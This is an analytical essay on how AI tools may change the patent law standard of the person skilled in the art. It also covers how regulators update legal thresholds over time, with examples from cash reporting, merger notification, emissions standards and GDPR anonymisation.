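The Supreme Court set out the American method in *Graham v. John Deere* (1966). An examiner or court establishes what the prior art (the relevant material already public) contains, how the invention differs from it, and the level of ordinary skill in the field. Objective evidence, such as other people's failure to solve the same problem, also counts.

The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, used to call a combination of known elements obvious only if something in the prior art taught, suggested or motivated it. In *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007), the Supreme Court ruled that this could not be the only test. It described the skilled person as "a person of ordinary creativity, not an automaton". An invention can now be obvious if it was "obvious to try", meaning the skilled person had a limited number of known options and could reasonably expect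 one to work.

Patent owners want the skilled person to be less capable, and their opponents want that person to be more capable. Ryan Abbott's *Everything Is Obvious* (2019) describes a dispute over oil-refining catalysts in which Mobil, the patent owner, proposed somebody with a bachelor's degree and Amoco proposed somebody with a doctorate. The court chose somebody with a master's degree and two or three years' experience. The Federal Circuit's list of factors for determining the level of skill includes workers' education and the speed of innovation, but not the tools workers use.

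The European Patent Office (EPO), which grants patents for most European countries, uses the problem-solution approach. The examiner finds the closest prior art, identifies how the invention differs from it and works out what technical problem the difference solves. The examiner then considers whether the skilled person would have arrived at the same solution. Tools fit more easily into this test, because the EPO's *Person skilled in the art* gives the skilled person the means for routine work and experimentation "which are normal for the field of technology".

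Both systems assess skill as of a particular date. American law uses the effective filing date, and the EPO uses the filing date or the date of an earlier application on which the applicant relies. A year's difference can matter in a fast-moving field. XEPC's *Definition of the person skilled in the art*, a collection of EPO case law, describes a genetic engineering case in which the board assessed skill as of October 1981. Scientists had cloned considerably more genes by then than by the relevant date in an earlier case, a little over a year before, and the board took their growing experience into account.

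AI affects the skilled person's ability more than their knowledge, because the law already presumes that they know all the prior art in their field. For this reason, Judge Learned Hand called the inventor "a mythically omniscient worker in his chosen field". A search tool can hardly add to that knowledge, but it could add material from distant fields, which American law ignores unless it is reasonably pertinent to the inventor's problem. A biologist's paper might become pertinent to an electrical engineer once engineers routinely use software that searches both subjects.

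### A molecule in a known class

Suppose chemists have published a class of 20,000 related compounds that block an enzyme involved in inflammation. All but four also damage the liver, and nobody knows which four are safe. In 2015 a laboratory can make and test 200 compounds a year, so a year's work has about a 4 per cent chance of finding a safe one. A company finds one and applies for a patent. The class was an obvious place to look, but a skilled chemist had no reason to expect success with this compound, so the company has a good case.

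By 2028 most laboratories in the field use an AI model that ranks all 20,000 compounds in a day. Chemists know from experience that its top 50, which they can test in three months, usually include a safe one. The company now applies for a patent on another of the four compounds, which is eleventh on the list. An ordinary chemist would have tested it with a reasonable expectation of success, so it is probably obvious, and the shift is a silent one.

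The tool has to be good enough to change what a chemist can expect. If it narrowed the field only to 5,000 compounds, a year of testing would still have about a 15 per cent chance of success. The company could also defend its second patent if the compound had a valuable effect that neither the model nor the literature suggested, such as an ability to reach the brain.

Carpmaels & Ransford's *AI and inventive step*, a law firm's commentary, notes that the EPO sometimes applies a lower "try-and-see" threshold when a suggestion is easy to test. The firm doubts that AI output will often be reliable enough for this, particularly if the model cannot explain its conclusions. Reliability is a fair requirement, but an explanation seems less important. If a model's shortlists have usually worked, a chemist has good reason to test the next one even without knowing how the model produced it.

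The EPO already treats one class of molecules much this way. Under its 2026 Guidelines, which Bucher quotes in *Antibody Claims*, it is obvious to arrive at alternative antibodies "exclusively by applying techniques known in the art". Bucher notes that applicants also benefit, because the EPO assumes that others can do the remaining work routinely and so grants broad antibody claims on little disclosure. A patent application must teach a skilled person to make the invention, and a more capable person needs less teaching. AI could therefore help the first applicant in a field to claim a whole class of molecules while making it harder for later applicants to patent individual ones.

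### Abbott's argument

Abbott, a law professor, argues that because patents limit competition and can obstruct later research, the law should reserve them for advances that would not have occurred in the ordinary course of work. To identify those advances, the law compares an invention with what the average worker in the field could do. Average workers already use computers to search, analyse data and run simulations. Abbott expects that machines will later produce inventions themselves and that using such machines will become the standard way to do research. If the legal standard did not account for this, average workers could routinely patent what the machines produced, and the public would bear the harms of patents without getting anything exceptional in return.

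Abbott concludes from these premises that courts should now add a sixth factor, "technologies used by active workers", to the Federal Circuit's list. Once inventive machines are the standard means of research in a field, Abbott would redefine the skilled person as an inventive machine and drop the limit on prior art from distant fields. At the logical extreme, every invention would be obvious to commonly used machines and nobody would get a patent. Abbott thinks this would be acceptable because inventions would by then appear without the incentive of a patent.

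The sixth factor follows easily from existing law, since a court cannot sensibly describe an average chemist's abilities while ignoring the chemist's equipment. The later steps depend on more than the quality of the machines. Written Description's *We Robot Comments on Ryan Abbott's Everything is Obvious* (2018), a reply on a patent law blog, points out that many promising drug candidates are already obvious. Companies need patents to recover the cost of clinical trials, which the industry describes as central to the cost of about $2.2 billion for each approved drug. In the example, AI finds the second compound in a day, but someone must still pay for its trials.

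Abbott accepts that medicines may need some protection and suggests other ways to provide it, such as the twelve years of market exclusivity that new biological drugs receive in the United States. This is better than keeping an outdated definition of the skilled person, because it pays for the testing without requiring courts to treat an easy discovery as difficult. But courts cannot create such a right, and if they raise the standard before legislatures act, some useful drugs may go untested.

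### Access, inventiveness and evidence

A common reply to Abbott is that access to AI is uneven. In an earlier consultation, some commenters told the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) that AI had not reached every field. This is a good reason to examine each field separately, and Abbott suggests using the office's own narrow subclasses to do so. The international association AIPPI takes a similar position. Its *USPTO issues new inventorship guidance for AI-assisted inventions* describes the skilled person as a hypothetical human who uses AI only if an average practitioner in the field would be expected to.

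Uneven access would still affect who gets patents. A small laboratory without the commonly used model would have to meet a standard based on it, while a company with a better private model or unpublished data could keep producing inventions that ordinary practitioners cannot match. Abbott expects unpublished data to become an important source of patentable inventions, at least until machines can invent without it.

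Others object that the skilled person is by definition not inventive. In the genetic engineering case, the EPO's board assumed that even a team of specialists lacked the imagination to solve problems without an existing routine method. Abbott answers that a machine's output stops being inventive once everyone in the field can routinely obtain it. That seems right, because asking a standard model for candidates can be as routine as using a microscope. The law can reach this result without replacing the skilled person with a machine, and the American statute's reference to a "person" makes that replacement harder to justify.

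Proving what an AI would have produced is harder. In *Generative AI and the Problem-Solution Approach*, Gierse, Buchheim and colleagues consider taking the technical problem used in the EPO's test and giving it to a model released before the filing date. Anyone can archive an open-weight model and run it years later. But hindsight can distort the result, because the examiner formulates the problem only after reading about the invention. Hindsight can similarly distort a court's decision about what knowledge was accessible in a product liability case.

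The answers also vary from one run to the next. If a model proposes the patented compound in 2 per cent of runs, an opponent who runs it 100 times has an 87 per cent chance of seeing the compound at least once. One successful run would be weak evidence of obviousness. A tribunal should ask for every prompt, the number of runs and the number of other candidates the model proposed. It should also ask whether a practitioner with a normal budget would have got as far as testing the right one. Abbott would limit the exercise, for example by giving a machine the public prior art and one day to design a catalyst. He would refuse a patent only if the invention was obvious to all the machines chosen to represent the field.

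Even a fair experiment may not address the main difficulty. Written Description observes that the hard part of many inventions is recognising the problem, and that few cases seem to depend on exactly how skilled the imagined person is. If a model finds a liver-safe compound when asked, that does not show that anybody would have thought to look for one.

### What the patent offices and courts have said

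On 30 April 2024, the USPTO published a request for comments in the Federal Register (2024), with 15 questions and a deadline of 29 July. It asked whether the skilled "person" must be human, how to determine which AI tools are in common use, and whether it still made sense to limit prior art by field. It also asked how to judge a reasonable expectation of success when an AI system's results are unpredictable. The office said it had not taken a position.

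The USPTO still had no specific guidance on the skilled person two years later. At a webinar on 29 April 2026, according to Snell & Wilmer's *Inside the USPTO’s AI Rollout* (2026), an official listed the abilities of a skilled person equipped with AI among the issues the office was monitoring. The office was also considering whether applicants should disclose the AI tools they had used. Abbott had proposed such disclosures to learn when machines do most of the inventing in a field. But applicants would have a reason to understate their use of AI if their answers could raise the standard for their next application.

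Messinger reports in *USPTO PHOSITA Still Not a Person with an All-Knowing AI Tool* that the generative AI models the USPTO is developing for examiners must apply the standard of a conventional skilled person, one without a wide-ranging AI tool. This choice is provisional. The USPTO's November 2025 guidance on inventorship does not address obviousness, but it treats AI systems as tools that human inventors use. An applicant who relies on that description will find it harder to argue that the same systems are irrelevant to what ordinary practitioners can do.

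American courts have apparently not yet ruled on whether ordinary skill includes the use of generative AI. The EPO's boards of appeal have mostly considered a different question, whether a chatbot's answers can serve as evidence. In case T 1193/23, decided in April 2025, the owner of a patent on a spinning machine read out answers from ChatGPT to support its interpretation of the patent. The board called them irrelevant. As IPPT's *ChatGPT cannot be considered representative of the skilled person* (2025) explains, the user does not know what data produced an answer, which can also depend heavily on how the question is worded. GJE's *AI chatbot output as evidence at the EPO* adds that chatbots may draw on documents published after the relevant date.

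An archived model would avoid the problem with dates, but not the other two. The decision is therefore a warning about careless evidence and does not settle whether a skilled person may use AI to solve a technical problem. Gierse and colleagues say the prevailing view in autumn 2025 was that the EPO's skilled person did not yet routinely use AI this way.

In February 2026 another board dismissed an appeal in the long dispute over DABUS, an AI system that its owner had tried to name as an inventor. Just Patent Law (2026) quotes the board's statement that inventions developed using AI can involve an inventive step if they are not obvious to a skilled person. Inventive step depends on what would be obvious to ordinary practitioners who have AI themselves, not on how the inventor reached the result, so even an invention made without AI can be obvious.

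### Machine-generated prior art

Published AI output can also block patents. A company could use a model to describe millions of compounds and post the list online, and competitors' later claims to those compounds might then no longer be new. Output that a model could have produced but never did does not count as prior art in this way.

The USPTO's request raised doubts about how to treat such lists. American law counts a publication as prior art only if interested practitioners could find it with reasonable diligence, which may be difficult among millions of unreviewed pages. If a document describes the whole invention, examiners also presume that its instructions work unless the applicant shows otherwise. This presumption is hard to justify for text that no human has checked. Dropping it for such text would be better than ignoring everything a machine wrote, since some of it will be correct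 and useful.

### New applicants and existing patents

Because the law assesses skill as of the filing date, later tools do not make an existing patent obvious. If a competitor challenges the company's 2015 patent in 2030, the court must imagine a chemist without the 2028 model. Better tools do make it harder for new applicants to show that their inventions are not obvious, so they have a reason to file before a tool becomes standard.

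AI can still endanger old patents by finding old documents. If a forgotten paper from 2009 described the company's compound, the patent was never valid, even if nobody noticed until an AI search found the paper in 2030.

Patents granted in the next few years also risk being invalidated later. An examiner in 2027 may allow a claim on the assumption that a skilled chemist works without AI, but a court in 2033 may find that most chemists were already using it when the company applied. The court would then invalidate the patent under the 2027 standard, which the patent office had not yet recognised.

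## Ways to write a moving baseline, and their legal limits

Lawmakers had to keep numbers and technical standards up to date long before AI made the problem urgent, so their techniques have a track record in fields such as banking and air pollution.

| Technique | What triggers a change | Who decides | How fast it works | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | A new law or regulation | The legislature or an agency | Years or decades | Nobody acts, and the number stops serving its purpose |
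| Index | New official statistics | A formula in the law | Usually a year | The index tracks the wrong thing |
| Scheduled expert review | A deadline | An agency, with expert advice | Eight years or more | The agency misses the deadline |
| Sunset clause | An expiry date | The legislature or an agency | At once, if nobody renews | Renewal becomes routine |
| Expiring certificate | An expiry date | An expert or testing body | A few years | There are too few experts |
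| Grandfathering | A major modification, or the end of a transition period | Mostly the owner | As owners replace old things | Owners keep old things in use |

### Cash reports and merger notifications

American banks, casinos and some other businesses must report to the Treasury when a customer pays in or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day. The reports help the police trace criminal money. According to GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), the Treasury set this limit by regulation in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. The original limit was equivalent to $72,880 in 2023 money, so after inflation the limit was worth about a seventh of its original value. Grocery shops, restaurants and petrol stations now appear in more of the reports than any other kinds of business.

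Businesses filed 12.9 million reports in fiscal year 2002 and 20.9 million in 2023. Inflation contributed to the increase, as did software that became better than bank tellers at adding up a customer's smaller transactions. To isolate the effect of inflation, GAO applied an inflation-adjusted limit to the filed reports and found that it would have cut their number by at least 90 per cent in every year since 2014. Even a limit of $20,000 would have cut the number by 65 per cent in 2023.

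In 2023 law enforcement agencies looked at less than 3 per cent of the reports from the previous ten years. Yet GAO's survey suggests that 76 per cent of the agencies think a higher limit would make it harder to fight crime. They search the reports when they investigate somebody, so an unopened report may still prove useful. But that argument would justify almost any limit, and about half of the agencies thought a lower one would help them.

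Official studies in 2004 and 2019 led to no change in the $10,000 limit. In July 2026 members of Congress from both parties pressed the head of the Treasury's financial crimes agency to raise it (Roland, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the department might do so (PYMNTS, *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*, 2026). Two bills, the Senate Banking Committee's *STREAMLINE Act* and the House Financial Services Committee's *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act* (2026), would raise the limit to $30,000 and then update it every five years. Most banks want a higher limit. Most police agencies oppose one, and the limit will stay where it is if nobody decides.

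Merger law also started with a fixed number. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department before large mergers, and the main threshold was $15 million until 2001. The agencies' *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2000* (2001) records a rise from 1,529 reported transactions in fiscal year 1991 to 4,926 in 2000. Congress raised the threshold to $50 million from February 2001, and by fiscal year 2002 the number had fallen to 1,187, according to the FTC.

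Congress also indexed the new limit to gross national product (GNP), the total income of a country's residents and companies. Since 2005 the FTC has calculated it each year as

limit = $50 million × (latest GNP / GNP in the year to September 2003).

This gave a threshold of $126.4 million in 2025 and $133.9 million from 17 February 2026 (Prosek and Chadd, 2026, *FTC's 2026 Adjustments to HSR Filing Thresholds, HSR Filing Fees*). Inflation alone would have raised it to about $90 million. The FTC and Department of Justice's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report Fiscal Year 2025* counts 2,006 transactions that year, not many more than the 1,832 in 2016. The total still follows the market for mergers, and it more than doubled between 2020 and 2021. The boom of the 1990s also explains part of the earlier rise, so comparing the two periods exaggerates the effect of indexing, and GAO's recalculation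 of the cash reports is better evidence of that effect.

Because the merger limit follows a formula, it can change without a vote, and there is little to challenge in court. The FTC's discretionary changes are more vulnerable to legal challenge. It introduced a longer notification form in February 2025, and a federal court struck it down a year later.

But indexing a threshold preserves any mistake in the original number. *Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann 2019) studied the deals that Congress exempted in 2001. Investigations of such deals fell almost to zero, and mergers between competitors rose sharply, almost entirely because companies responded to the lack of scrutiny. A small deal can do a lot of harm in a small market, and GNP does not measure that harm. A compute threshold that followed the largest training run would have the same weakness, and there would be no official statistics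 to base it on.

### Reviews with a deadline

For industrial emissions, the EU relies on engineers instead of a formula. Its Joint Research Centre brings together national officials, companies and environmental groups to compare how existing plants in an industry perform and produce a reference document on the best available techniques. After a vote by the member states, the Commission turns the document's conclusions into a binding decision, and national authorities then have four years to bring existing permits into line with it.

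The Commission aims to revise each document within eight years. The document on large combustion plants, mostly power stations, dated from 2006, and the Commission adopted new conclusions only in 2017. Existing plants had until August 2021 to comply, 15 years after the previous document. In January 2021 the EU's General Court annulled the decision adopting the 2017 conclusions because the Commission had applied the wrong voting rules, but kept it in effect for up to a year so the Commission could adopt it again.

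The reviews also depend on data from the companies that run the plants. Greenpeace found in 2015 that more than half the members of the combustion working group worked for these companies or their lobby groups. A company gains if the group decides that an expensive technique is not yet "available".

The US Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its technology standards for toxic air pollution at least every eight years and revise them if necessary. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *The EPA Needs to Develop a Strategy to Complete Overdue Residual Risk* (2022) found that reviews were overdue for 93 of 169 industrial categories in November 2021, almost half of them by more than five years. Reviews were overdue most often for small sources of pollution, in 44 of 50 categories. Staff blamed the volume of work, limited resources and other priorities, but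 the agency had never calculated how many people it needed.

The EPA had started only 28 of the 93 overdue reviews, 25 of them because of court orders, settlements or the inspector general's earlier recommendations. The deadline was therefore useful mainly because people could sue once the agency missed it. The EU's AI Act requires the Commission to update its compute threshold "when necessary", so a claimant has no date to rely on.

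In 1984, Congress adopted a stronger remedy for hazardous waste, banning companies from putting many untreated wastes into the ground from certain dates unless the EPA had set treatment standards by then. This gave companies a reason to want the standards finished. The EPA issued the last main set in May 1990, the month of the final deadline. A compute threshold could have a similar default, with a formula in the law setting the new number if the regulator made no decision by a given date.

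### Expiry dates and exemptions

A sunset clause ends a law or exemption on a set date unless somebody renews it. The US Export Administration Act of 1979, the source of the foreign availability test, had an expiry date that should have made Congress reconsider export controls. Congress let the act lapse in 1994, but presidents kept the controls in force under emergency powers for most of the time until 2018, when Congress passed a permanent law.

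Renewal can also become the normal outcome. EU law restricts lead and other hazardous substances in electronics, with exemptions for uses that have no practicable substitute. For most equipment, an exemption lasts at most five years, but if a manufacturer applies for renewal in time, the exemption continues until the Commission decides. One exemption for lead in solder was due to end in July 2021 but stayed in force for over four more years while the Commission considered renewing it.

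The US Treasury uses short expiry dates for local cash-reporting rules. PolicyRisk's *Southwest Border Money Shops Face New Cash-Tracking Rules* describes an order that required money-transfer and exchange businesses in some border areas to report cash transactions of $1,000 or more. It ran from September 2025 to 6 March 2026, and PolicyRisk lists a new order that replaced it the next day. The Treasury therefore lowered the reporting threshold locally, though it had left the national threshold unchanged for half a century. A temporary measure is easier to adopt, and its opponents can hope that it will end.

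Certificates can expire as well. Some experts who certify American health data as de-identified voluntarily set an end date, while EU law requires one for medical devices. These certificates last at most five years, and a testing body must reassess the device before renewing one. When the EU introduced stricter rules, manufacturers needed new certificates by May 2024, and the testing bodies could not keep up. In March 2023 the EU postponed the deadline to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the type of device, to prevent shortages. If anonymised datasets needed new certificates every two years, a similar backlog would probably develop, because few people can test them properly.

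Grandfathering leaves existing things under the old law. In the 1970s Congress applied the strictest air pollution standards to new power stations, and to old ones only after a major modification. It expected the old stations to close soon. Instead, the exemption made them more valuable, and owners kept many running for decades while arguing in court about which repairs counted as modifications. The AI Act avoids this for general-purpose models by setting an end date. Developers of models from before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. An end date matters even more for datasets, because they don't wear out as power stations eventually do.

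### Who may change the law

Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), the Commission may use delegated acts to supplement or amend only the "non-essential elements" of a law. Parliament and the Council must decide the essential elements themselves and define the aims, content, scope and duration of the Commission's power. They can also reserve the right to block a delegated act or withdraw the power.

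Even a test method can affect an essential element. An EU directive called for labels showing how much energy household appliances consumed during use. The Commission's rules for vacuum cleaners relied on tests with an empty bag, although suction can fall as the bag fills. Dyson, which makes bagless cleaners, challenged the rules. In 2017 the CJEU held that measuring energy consumption during use was an essential element of the directive, and the General Court annulled the rules the next year.

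By this reasoning, the Commission can probably raise the AI Act's threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. The Act expressly allows it to amend the number, and the definition of high-impact capabilities would stay the same. But the Commission could not use this power to exempt all companies with small revenues, because Parliament and the Council chose to make the duties depend on the model. The power runs for five years from August 2024 and then renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects.

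In the United States, some state courts object when a legislature adopts the future decisions of an outside body. Pennsylvania's workers' compensation law required doctors to assess injuries using "the most recent edition" of a guide by the American Medical Association. In *Protz* (2017), the state's Supreme Court struck this provision down. The association, a private body, could have changed workers' benefits by publishing a new edition, and the legislature had given it no principles to follow. The legislature then passed a new law that named the sixth edition.

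Federal agencies similarly adopt one edition of an outside publication when they incorporate it into a regulation, and later revisions have no legal effect until the agency approves them. Federal courts still let agencies rely on private help. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a telecommunications subsidy scheme in which a private company prepares the financial estimates, because the agency makes the final decision.

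A state law that covered every AI model above a private benchmark company's latest pass mark would therefore be vulnerable, especially if the company also worked for the developers it tested. A safer law would have a public agency consider the benchmark and publish its own pass mark. The abandoned American control on model weights, whose scope changed with the best published model, had some of this protection because government bodies were to advise on the comparison.

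A standard such as "reasonably likely to be used" raises less of a delegation problem, because nobody exercises a delegated power when AI makes identification easier and so changes what the standard covers. The legal difficulty is whether people can know what the standard currently requires.

### Fair notice

The European Convention on Human Rights and the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights forbid punishment for something that was not an offence when the person did it. The US Constitution bans retroactive criminal laws, and its guarantee of due process requires fair notice before an agency imposes a penalty. In *FCC v. Fox* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside the Federal Communications Commission's decisions against two broadcasters over brief swearing and nudity, because the agency had tightened its policy after the programmes aired.

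In that case the judges could compare the date of the new policy with the dates of the programmes. An unannounced shift has no such date, so courts may disagree with a regulator about when the legal position changed, even if they agree that it has.

Notice also depends on access to the text. EU tobacco law refers to international standards for measuring tar and nicotine, which the EU had not published and readers had to buy. The CJEU held in *Stichting Rookpreventie Jeugd* (2022) that these standards could bind cigarette manufacturers, who had access to them, but not the general public. A regulator could keep benchmark questions secret to prevent cheating, but a developer would have a strong complaint if it could not find out the pass mark.

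Requiring proof of fault makes a shifting definition fairer. American drug law covers close chemical relatives of certain banned substances, so its scope grows whenever chemists invent a new one. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must prove a seller knew the substance was illegal or knew the features that made it so. The Court noted that this requirement reduces concerns about vagueness.

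The GDPR has a weaker requirement of the same kind, which the CJEU explained in *Deutsche Wohnen* (C-807/21) in December 2023. Berlin's data protection authority had fined the property company about €14.5 million for keeping tenants' personal data longer than necessary. The Court held that an authority can fine a company without identifying the employee responsible, but only if the company broke the law intentionally or negligently. A company is at fault in this sense if it could not have been unaware that its conduct was unlawful, even if it did not know it was infringing the GDPR.

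### A dataset that became personal

Suppose a Dutch survey company published 5,000 anonymous employee comments in 2021 and has sold access to them since. In autumn 2025, unknown to the company, AI agents become able to identify cheaply who wrote some of the comments, and people are reasonably likely to use them for this. In March 2026 several newspapers report on experiments in which agents identified people from similar comments. In June an employee complains that a manager has identified her from her comment, but the company keeps selling access until September.

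The company has held personal data since autumn 2025. If such agents were not reasonably foreseeable in 2021, its original publication is still lawful, and a fine for it would be retroactive punishment. But each later sale is a new act, so applying the GDPR to sales made after the shift would not be retroactive.

The company also could not easily argue that the definition is too uncertain to apply. The GDPR's Recital 26 refers to technological developments, so the company had notice that its data might not stay anonymous. It had no notice of when this would happen, but *Deutsche Wohnen* largely protects it against that uncertainty. Until March 2026, an authority would have difficulty proving negligence unless the company had ignored earlier warnings.

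The period from March to June is harder to judge. A company that sells data should probably follow well-publicised research on re-identification, while a school that once posted a survey might reasonably miss it. After the June complaint, the company could no longer claim to be unaware. The EDPB's lenient footnote on earlier assessments would not help much, since it appeared only in July.

Fines require fault, but the data protection authority can order the company to stop the sales or delete the comments even if the company was not at fault. The employee can also claim compensation if she proves that the infringement harmed her. The CJEU held later in December 2023 that the law presumes fault in such claims, so the company would have to prove that it was not responsible.

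American merger law deals more openly with innocent mistakes. The FTC and Department of Justice say they generally do not seek penalties from a company that inadvertently failed to report a deal, if it files promptly after discovering the mistake, explains it acceptably and has not broken the law before. They received 31 late filings of this kind in fiscal year 2025. Under data protection law, a company that tests its data may at present only create evidence that it knew about a problem. Data protection authorities could promise similar leniency to holders who retest their data and act within, say, three months of finding a problem.

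### Proposals for adaptive AI rules

In June 2025 an expert group appointed by California's governor recommended that AI laws include ways to update their thresholds and, if necessary, replace the metrics they are based on. The yearly recommendations under California's SB 53 partly follow this advice.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a moving starting date for the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems. The duties would have begun only after the Commission confirmed that technical standards and other support were available, or at the latest in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Before those dates, companies would not have had to comply without standards to work with. But they could not have known the starting date in advance, and those that help to write the standards could have gained time by working slowly. Legislators replaced the moving date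 with fixed dates in July 2026.

In a January 2026 paper for the Institute for Law & AI, Cullen O'Keefe and Kevin Frazier suggested that some duties begin only when AI tools can do the compliance work cheaply enough. Progress in AI would then bring those duties into force. This would spare small companies an early burden, but somebody would have to measure compliance costs, and developers would have a reason to report high ones. The duties would also begin too late if dangerous capabilities arrived before good compliance software.

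Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced in September 2025, would let AI companies apply to the White House's science office for renewable two-year exemptions from federal rules. Such exemptions could adapt quickly to a new product, but they are more open to lobbying than the other proposals here because an official decides which individual companies get them.

Critics of adaptive rules object that flexibility makes the law less predictable and gives companies more chances to influence it. The merger limit suggests that the loss of predictability can be small, because although the limit changes every year, companies can estimate the next figure from public statistics and get 30 days' notice. AI developers need more notice than that, so a new compute threshold should apply only to training runs that start after it is published. Unpredictability is a greater problem when officials may change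 a rule at any time and need not publish their reasons.

The second drawback, lobbying, is harder to avoid. A regulator that revises a threshold every year gives companies a yearly chance to lobby it, and they know more about their models than it does. Fixed rules attract lobbying too, as the dispute over cash reports shows, but a company that wants to change one usually has to persuade a legislature in public. Publishing the evidence and the submissions would help outsiders challenge a bad decision. A formula would leave less to lobby about, but no formula yet measures dangerous capabilities well enough to replace the regulator's judgement.
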